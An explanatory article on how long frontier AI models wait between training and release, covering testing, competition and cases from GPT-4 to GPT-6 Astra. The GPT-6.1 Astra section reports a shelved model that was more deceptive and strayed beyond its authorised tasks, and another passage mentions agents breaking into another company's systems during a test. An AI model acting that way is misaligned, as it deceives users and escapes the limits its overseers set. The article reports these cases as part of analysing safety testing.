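# The time lag between finishing an AI model and releasing it: effects on safety testing and competition

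## From the end of training to public release: the stages and how long they take

The release lag of an AI model is the time between the end of its training and the day any customer can use it. For frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far, published figures range from one week to ten months, though they don't all count from the same event. During the lag, the developer turns the raw model into a product, tests it for dangerous abilities, and builds safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring to limit misuse or harmful action. Meanwhile, competitors continue training their own models, and the developer's staff may use the new model for weeks before anyone else can.

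A longer lag gives both testers and rivals more time. How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on what companies do during those weeks or months, which they have only partly disclosed. Most of the published information comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The stages in order

Developers first collect text, code and images up to a data cutoff, and the main body of training material contains nothing newer. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across all of this text. Training runs take months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, studied 38 models and found that frontier training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch also calculated an upper limit of roughly nine months, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start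 later and use newer ones. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach this limit in 2027.

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given, which makes it awkward to use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that expert testers struggled to get the raw model to show the behaviour they wanted to study. Developers address this in post-training, where they fine-tune the model on further data and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. For GPT-4, the scores came from the preferences of human raters. Later models also learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

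During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls them "snapshots". For some of its risk tests, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. Towards the end of training, a few checkpoints become candidates for release. The developer compares them using evaluations, which are tests with set tasks and a scoring method, and red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make the model behave harmfully or get past its safeguards.

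Internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model for ordinary work, comes next or often somewhat earlier. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour behavioural review. Most of the published test results came from a later, final snapshot. OpenAI's staff waited a little longer for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it launched in September 2026. The model had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether it acts as its developers intend) and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could widely use it as a coding agent.

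The developer also gives a checkpoint to outside testers, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and non-profit groups such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Some models then go to a limited set of customers or partners. General availability is when any customer may use the model. Around that day, the developer normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

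The stages usually begin in this order, but they overlap a good deal. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 and gave them successive versions while post-training continued. With GPT-4o, the overlap continued past the launch on 13 May 2024. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's AI-assisted compilation of dates from system cards and testers' reports, quotes OpenAI as giving red-teamers access from early March to late June. Adding up the lengths of the stages would therefore overstate the total time. The release date depends on whichever piece of work finishes last, which might be a classifier, a contract with a cloud provider, or more training after a bad evaluation result.

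Some models never reach public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider may use a model only in-house for its whole lifetime.

### What counts as finished

A company can truthfully call a model finished when pre-training has produced the raw model, when post-training has produced the final weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), when the filters and monitoring around those weights work well enough, or when management has signed off. Sign-off can come months after pre-training ends but may come only days after the final weights are ready.

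Strictly, the release lag starts when the model's weights are final. Companies hardly ever publish that date, so most figures start from some other point, and people compare them as if they all started from the same one. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024, and "training" could have meant pre-training or the whole process. The lag could have been as short as two months or as long as nine, depending on what he meant.

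The release date is nearly as hard to pin down as the end of training, because different users can get access at different times. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and developers building it into their own software got access a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

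For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the gap can be wider. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access begins, when the weights are published, and when a given kind of user can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered hosted access the same day, then published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run them, so most people still cannot run the model themselves.

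The lag for a given model can also differ by region, because some places get it later than others. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 68 cases in which AI products reached those markets late or not at all, and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law.

### GPT-4 and the argument over its seven months

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", but in the same sentence described improving the model from then on. August 2022 is therefore the end of pre-training, or close to it, and not the date of the final weights. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023, about seven months later.

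The lag is very different when measured from other starting points. A reference page titled *GPT 4* lists a data cutoff of September 2021, so most of the model's knowledge stopped eighteen months before its release. OpenAI reports running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before its public release, although it had already tested closely related versions.

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 a month before OpenAI released it, so they did not wait the full seven months. OpenAI demonstrated the model to Microsoft in the summer of 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, which draws on an account by Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas. Microsoft built an early version into its Bing search engine and opened that to testers in February 2023.

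Many people have said that OpenAI held back the finished GPT-4 for half a year to test its safety, and the model's system card gives grounds for this view. It names "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch sets off a race in which safety standards fall, as one reason OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk, attacked the model over several rounds, and staff added mitigations before testing began again. The launch version refused many requests that the early version had helped with, such as planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods.

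Sceptics replied at the time that OpenAI might just be describing how long it takes to make a raw model useful. Much of the evidence supports them, since the released model had improvements that customers would pay for. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI credited the six months with its best results so far on factuality, steerability and staying within guardrails. OpenAI staff told Fortune (2023) that the six months of fine-tuning were for ease of use as well as safety. The launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on one internal test of avoiding made-up facts, and 29 points higher on another. It also had a longer context (the amount of text it can take in at once) and solved problems better than the versions the outside testers had seen.

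OpenAI says it trained GPT-4 with data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to reduce made-up facts. ChatGPT only came out on 30 November 2022, so at least part of the released model's post-training could not have happened before December. This is close to decisive evidence against the claim that GPT-4 was ready in August and held back only for safety testing. The Bing chatbot also argued with users and scolded them in February 2023, which suggests that it had not been ready since August, although Microsoft's own modifications may be part of the cause.

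The sceptics can also overstate their case. The training that teaches a model to follow instructions is largely the same training that teaches it to refuse dangerous ones, so probably not even the people who did the work could divide the seven months into a safety part and a product part. The evidence suggests that it was some time in the winter before OpenAI had a version good enough to sell under its own name. It could then have deliberately delayed the release by weeks, perhaps a couple of months, but a deliberate delay of seven months is very unlikely.

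OpenAI considered waiting longer. It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how changes to the launch would affect the race. They predicted that delaying another six months would slow the race. OpenAI launched in March and did not say in its account whether the forecast affected the date.

Even the "six months" is best read as a rough description of a busy period. The *GPT 4* page quotes the same sentence from OpenAI with "eight months" instead, apparently from an earlier text, and counting by the calendar gives seven. OpenAI adds that some of the safety work began before that period, on earlier checkpoints.

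### What outsiders can date and what they must infer

Release dates and system card dates are public. Testers often report the date they first got access. Developers occasionally disclose internal dates too. Anthropic, for example, disclosed when its staff first used Mythos Preview.

European law requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, including the latest date of collection and the date the model entered the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a web crawl that ended around May 2026, some data collected as late as 6 August, and market entry on 3 September. If the August data went into the version that OpenAI launched, training cannot have ended before 6 August, and the lag in the strict sense was four weeks at most. Whether it did is slightly uncertain, because OpenAI states that its disclosures on training data also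 cover later releases of the model.

The public usually learns through leaks that a model has finished pre-training. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud, and that Altman's memo to staff promised a very strong model within "a few weeks". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5 when OpenAI released it about a month after the report. If the report was right about the stage, that is a remarkably short time between pre-training and release. However, leaked accounts of training can easily mistake one stage for another, and some outside analysts suspected that the work that ended in March was a later stage of reinforcement learning, which would mean that pre-training had ended earlier.

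Frequent releases also don't imply a short lag. GPT-5.5 arrived six weeks after GPT-5.4, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, attributed the pace to competition. A company with several models in the pipeline could release one every six weeks even if each had waited half a year after training.

The hardest date to establish is when a model would have come out without a delay. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release timing had already been unclear. Without a planned date, nobody can calculate how long the delay was. For models that stay inside the company, outsiders may lack every date and most of the test results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that if outsiders cannot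 judge what the best unreleased models can do, they also cannot judge how much harm a thief could do with one.

### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The longest lag cited for any model is ten months, for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for that long. A footnote explains that "Q*", the reported name of an internal project, existed by November 2023, and o1 came out in September 2024. Ten months is a fair estimate of how far ahead of the public an OpenAI employee was, which is what Buck wanted to know, but it is a poor measure of release lag because a promising research result is a long way from a finished model. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before the launch, but the date the model's weights became final is unknown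 outside OpenAI.

For models released in 2025, the best available dates are when outside testers first got access. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release. The UK's AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before release and started testing Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before release. These intervals must be shorter than the time from the end of pre-training to release. They could be longer than the time from finishing the final model to releasing it, because testers may receive an earlier checkpoint, as AISI did with Sonnet 4.5.

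| Model | Starting point | End point | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training "finished" (in effect pre-training), August 2022 | Public release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | OpenAI; *GPT 4* |
| o1 | Q* project known to exist, November 2023 | Release of the preview, September 2024 | About 10 months | Buck |
| o1-preview | METR's first access, 3 September 2024 | Release, 12 September 2024 | 9 days | miclchen |
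| GPT-5 | METR's first checkpoint, 10 July 2025 | Release, 7 August 2025 | 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's first access, 22 September 2025 | Release, 29 September 2025 | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's testing begins, 13 November 2025 | Release, 24 November 2025 | 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026; selected partners only | 42 days, with no general availability | Anthropic |
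| GPT-5.5 | Reported end of pre-training, March 2026 | Release, 23 April 2026 | About 1 month | The Decoder; OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Latest training data, 6 August 2026 | EU market entry, 3 September 2026 | 28 days | OpenAI |

Buck thinks that companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, mainly because of competition. In Buck's view, OpenAI's lead has shrunk since ChatGPT, and it probably could not hold back a leading model for seven months again. The table supports the claim that releases now come sooner, provided the intervals are measured from the same starting point. From the start of outside testing, release took about seven months for GPT-4, roughly two and a half for GPT-4o, and between one and four weeks for the later 2024 and 2025 models with known dates. From the reported end of pre-training, the interval fell from seven months for GPT-4 to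 about one for GPT-5.5, though this comparison relies on a single leak.

The cause is harder to determine. Competition surely matters, but OpenAI also had far more practice at post-training by 2025, and a modest update to an existing model needs less new work than GPT-4 did.

In 2026, Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. It gave the model only to partners who would use it for defence. Buck treated this case as a small exception, since Anthropic had published test results about a month after internal use began (six weeks, by Anthropic's dates). He also allowed that the trend could reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead and felt less pressure to release. Mythos Preview fits that scenario only loosely. Anthropic did report a striking leap in capability, but it said it held the model back because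 of the danger.

On 9 June, fifteen weeks after its staff started using Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes it as a newer model that scored modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks before Anthropic added safeguards that block such work for ordinary users.

GPT-6 Astra is the better test of the competition theory, because OpenAI slowed down while Fable 5 was already on the market. On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then held back parts of the model's development and release for "several weeks" while it strengthened its protections. It launched Astra 27 days after the finding. So a developer with a strong rival did slow down to build safeguards,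 which a simple racing theory would not predict. The delay lasted weeks rather than months, which fits Buck's guess about how long a delay OpenAI could tolerate.

Part of the slowdown happens during training, where it delays a model's release without lengthening the lag between the end of training and release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Astra was not one of those agents, but some of its training stopped too. OpenAI put a larger run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August. If developers do more of their waiting during training, release lags could stay at a few weeks while models take much longer to arrive.

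Companies may begin to hold finished models longer before release. In November 2026, Mills reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Neither company has said when it finished training those models.

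## How a finished model goes out of date while it waits

A finished model's weights don't change while it waits for release, so a model that could find a certain bug in August can still find it in March. But it becomes less competitive with the alternatives available to customers. Rivals release better models, and cheaper models reach the same standard. Its training data becomes outdated, and researchers find better ways to train. Meanwhile, the developer's next model gets closer to completion, until the old one is hardly worth launching.

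Stale knowledge is the easiest of these problems to measure and probably the least serious. Each week of waiting adds a week between the data cutoff and release, but training has usually added months already. GPT-4's knowledge was about eleven months old when its pre-training ended. Developers can also add newer material late in post-training or let the model search the web. Old knowledge matters most in subjects that change weekly, such as software libraries. It also keeps aging after release, and a model on sale for a year ages far more in that time than during a six-week lag.

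### How long a model stays in front

The best public record of how fast models overtake each other is the Capabilities Index that Epoch AI maintains. It combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one scale. Epoch fits a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, and expects a model of capability C to score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

of the available marks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore gets half of them. Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, it can compare models that never took the same tests, even years apart. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores mean anything.

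Epoch AI found in July 2026 that GPT-4 had led this index for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at 98 days.

A model typically stays first for seven weeks, but companies often stay first for longer because they replace their own models. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company did not lose the lead to a rival.

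Some changes of leader are also too small to matter. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch's index with 161 points, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, and in its July figures GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 0.3 points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

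A company can lose first place on one ranking and keep it on another, and its customers may not care about either. On 4 September 2026, the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put it second to Claude Fable 5.1, while Epoch's index has Astra three points ahead. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led both indexes. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, from chip design to law, which they had built to cover the most valuable uses of frontier models.

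### What a delay costs in index points

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At that rate, a model held for L weeks loses roughly 15 × L/52 points relative to the frontier, which is about 1.7 points in six weeks and 7.5 in half a year.

The current rate may be somewhat higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored a record 174. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the top score rose 24 points in fifteen months, or about 19 a year. Ending the count on a record-breaking model overstates the rate, though, and ending it with GPT-6 Astra's 169 in September gives about 18.

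When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to a rough doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time. By that measure, at 15 points a year, a model that waits four months falls about one doubling behind. Six months can make an obvious difference on a particular task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in tests on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the best models went in that time from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

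Small gaps are much harder to notice. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 performed roughly equally, although Astra leads by three points on the index, or about ten weeks of growth, and has a 99% chance of being the more capable model according to the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Eleven tasks are a small sample, but a delay of a few weeks probably shows up on leaderboards without most users noticing it.

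### The chance of still being first

A company deciding whether to wait may care less about points than about whether its model will still be the best available. If the seven-week median is treated as a half-life, with half of the remaining leads ending every seven weeks, the chance that a lead survives L weeks is 2^(−L/7).

| Wait | Points lost at 15 a year | Points lost at 19 a year | Chance that a lead survives |
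|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 13 weeks | 3.8 | 4.8 | 28% |
| 26 weeks | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8% |
| 30 weeks (about GPT-4's seven months) | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5% |

The last column is not reliable enough for planning a release. The formula assumes that a lead is equally likely to end in any week, however long it has already lasted, and Epoch's data don't fit that assumption well. If a lead had a 28% chance of lasting 13 weeks, nearly five of the 17 models should have kept theirs that long, but only o1 and o1-mini did. The formula therefore overestimates the chance that a lead will survive a long wait. But it gives a lead as long as GPT-4's a chance of less than 1%, which suggests that the market was different in 2023.

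A bigger problem is that Epoch measures leads from one public release to the next, so a model waiting inside a company is not yet ranked. On the day it is finished, it may be far ahead of the best public model or slightly behind. Its margin on that day matters more than the average length of past leads. If the margin is m points and rivals improve by 15 points a year, the model stays ahead for about m/15 years. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 5 points above the previous record, which is a four-month lead at that rate.

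Rivals have release lags too. If every company held its models for six weeks longer, the models would all launch later but in the same order. A company loses its place only if it waits longer than the others, so its chance of still leading at launch depends partly on how long its rivals decide to wait, which it can't see.

### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

A model can lose its market while still ranking first if a much cheaper model does the same job. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, matched GPT-6 Astra in November at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had been out for eleven weeks. If OpenAI had held it back for those weeks, it would have launched a flagship that its own much cheaper model could already match. According to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The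 Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology.

Much of this comes from algorithmic progress, better methods that reach the same ability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, the amount a rival needs to match a finished model halves roughly every four and a half months, falling to 64% of the original amount after 13 weeks and 41% after 26 weeks.

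Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. (xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, on a speculative estimate by Epoch.) Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If progress came mainly from bigger data centres, a waiting model would go out of date as fast as rivals could build them, and outsiders could watch the construction. But better methods can make a waiting model out of date at any time, without warning.

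The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the clearest example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led Epoch AI's index for 84 days when OpenAI released o1-mini, which it sold as the small version, on 12 September. In the scores Epoch published in October 2025, o1-mini was almost 7 points higher. That gain, made in one day, equals more than five months of growth at the current rate. A developer holding back a conventional flagship model that September would have fallen behind by much more than the average suggests. A developer can recover some of the loss by applying new post-training methods to an old pre-trained model, but the result is a new model that has to be tested again.

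Whether models will age faster depends on why progress sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. Its main finding, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Readers can't check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

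The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a sceptical reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that was still running when METR's report came out. nostalgebraist points out that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to climb about twice as fast. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later. If so, the rate of 15 to 19 points a year could hold steady for a while. If coding agents are causing the acceleration instead, each generation of models could speed up the next, and a six-week wait would leave a finished model further behind every year. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models, which fits the second explanation slightly better,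 but Epoch cautions that it is only one data point.

### When a free model catches up

A waiting model also loses value once an open-weight model matches it, because anyone with enough hardware can then have the same ability without paying the developer. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models range from three to ten months, mostly because people define catching up differently.

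In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of about three months since January 2023 (1.1 to 5.3 months at 90% confidence), or 7 index points. The gap closed for a time when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reopened with o1-mini. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a gap of four months and 8 points. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can score a little lower and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. That figure agrees better with the index, since 8 points at 15 points a year is a little over six months.

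A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, looked at each benchmark individually instead of combining them into an index. It set score thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one reached each threshold. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reached several thresholds in January 2025 that o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. By mid-2026 the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks, similar to the gap Epoch found, and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't download and train on.

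The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune more heavily to public tests, which Epoch also suspects. If so, the private figure is the better guide to real work, though it has its own bias. Testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some of the private benchmarks also aren't fully private. The gap in general ability is probably between six and nine months. Cybersecurity results fit this estimate. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April on Epoch's cyber index, and a little below Claude Mythos Preview.

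All of these figures compare public releases. As Epoch notes, closed developers don't always release their best models, so open-weight models trail the best existing models by more than the measured gap. A finished model that only equals the best public one has perhaps half a year before a free equivalent exists, and each week the developer waits to release it takes a week off that lead.

### Sora

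OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024 but did not release it to the public until 9 December, almost ten months later. The preview clips ran for up to a minute and were far better than anything the public could make at the time. Until the release, only red-teamers and some artists and film-makers had access.

Three rival video generators appeared in June, while Sora was still unreleased: Kling from the Chinese company Kuaishou, Dream Machine from Luma, and Gen-3 Alpha from Runway. MiniMax, another Chinese company, followed with Hailuo around September. When Sora opened to paying ChatGPT users, it was one of several good video tools, and Google announced a strong competitor, Veo 2, a week later.

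The model that OpenAI released, Sora Turbo, was also different from the one it had previewed in February. It was much faster and made clips of up to 20 seconds. So the previewed model went out of date both because rivals caught up with it and because OpenAI replaced it. Caution was only part of the reason for the ten-month wait. In October 2024 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, told users that the company still had to perfect the model, deal with safety problems such as impersonation, and find enough computing power to serve it. The February version was a research preview, and OpenAI may never have been able to sell it as a product.

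The preview may have shortened Sora's lead. It showed competitors that the approach worked and gave them a standard to aim for, months before any customer could pay for Sora. Nobody can say how much of the June rush the preview caused, because those companies had been working on video before February. But a developer that expects a long wait before release has some reason to keep quiet about its model.

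### GPT-6.1 Astra and the choice to repair, hold or skip

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it at the end of September. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after that report.

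A developer with an unsatisfactory model can hold it, repair it or skip to the next one. Holding a model means leaving its weights unchanged, which makes sense when what's needed is outside the model, such as better monitoring, a filter, or time for other people to fix their software. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in August. Holding doesn't fix a model that deceives its users, because its behavior won't change unless the weights do.

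Repairing a model means training it further. This suits a fault in the model's behaviour, if the developer understands the cause well enough to remove it. But retraining changes the model, so the developer has to repeat many of the tests.

The value of a repair depends on how soon the next model will be ready. Suppose the successor is due in s weeks, and a repair with its new round of tests takes r weeks and works with probability p. The repaired model then gets p × (s − r) weeks on the market, on average, before the successor replaces it. With a successor seven weeks away, a four-week repair and a 70% chance of success, that comes to about two weeks. If the repair takes staff away from the successor and delays it by two weeks, the company gains nothing. With a successor thirty weeks away, the same repair gives the model about eighteen weeks on the market. These inputs are invented, apart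 from the seven weeks, but the arithmetic shows why a company that releases a model every six or seven weeks will often skip the repair. It also shows why OpenAI was right to keep working on GPT-4 in 2022, when it had nothing better on the way.

Skipping GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, because customers still got a smaller model from that generation. GPT-6.1 Sol was public by late October and scored 168 on Epoch's index, one point below GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did lose some ground, since GPT-6 Astra had shared first place on that index with Claude Opus 5.5 in October. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Claude Fable 5.2 had been out for a week, and Artificial Analysis ranked the new Astra second. No one outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have led in October, so skipping it could have lost the company anything from nothing to a few weeks in first place.

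A serious argument against skipping a deceptive model is that, if the company's training made it deceptive, a successor trained in much the same way may well have the same fault and be more capable. The company has to find the cause in either case, so skipping saves only the work of retraining and retesting the old weights. A company that skips under pressure to catch up may also be tempted to assume that the new version fixes the fault.

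It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has repaired a model or skipped it. GPT-6.2 Astra could be GPT-6.1 Astra with another six weeks of training, or a separate run that was already under way in September. Its price, 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra, doesn't show which.

### Models that waited and still led

A model can still rank first after a long wait. No public model passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index until eighteen months after GPT-4's pre-training ended, because it had a large lead and its competitors were improving slowly. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, the seven months before its release reduced that lead by less than 5 points. The same wait would now reduce a model's lead by nearly 9.

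GPT-6 Astra is a more recent and closer case. Despite its delay in August 2026, it scored 169 on Epoch's index at release, higher than any earlier public model and three points above Fable 5.1, though it ranked second on Artificial Analysis' list. At a rate of 15 points a year, a three-point lead equals about ten weeks of progress. Astra stayed first on Epoch's index for 67 days, or about nine and a half weeks, until Fable 5.2 arrived, although Opus 5.5 tied with it toward the end of that period.

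## How long testers get, and what more time finds

How much a delay improves safety depends on what people do with the time. One important use is testing by outsiders, who bring different methods and have no product to launch. Since late 2024, outside testers have usually had between three working days and three weeks with a new frontier model. That is enough time to run the tests they already have, but rarely enough to build a new one, and it often leaves no time to check whether a fix worked.

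### The documented windows

Most of the testing periods below come from miclchen, who quotes system cards and testers' reports. METR published a day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, gives the same dates for GPT-5.5 as OpenAI does.

| Model and release | Tester | Documented period | What the period covers |
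|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the reported work |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Work; access began four weeks before release |
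| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Time to evaluate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days | First access to draft report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed June 2026 | METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular | No dates published | |

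Testers may have access to a model for more days than they spend testing it. METR got o1-preview nine days before its launch but stopped testing after six. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included a weekend, which left six weekdays. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 that included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks.

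Testers can also lose access well before launch. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI released the model and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. OpenAI may have spent those two weeks studying SecureBio's results and acting on them, or doing unrelated work.

The testing periods in the table may not be typical, because developers don't publish them for many of their models. OpenAI gave SecureBio's testing dates for GPT-5.5 but gave none for its next flagship, GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes results from four outside groups without stating how long any of them had, and METR's own report on the model gives no access dates either.

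### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had the longest documented testing window for any recent model. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

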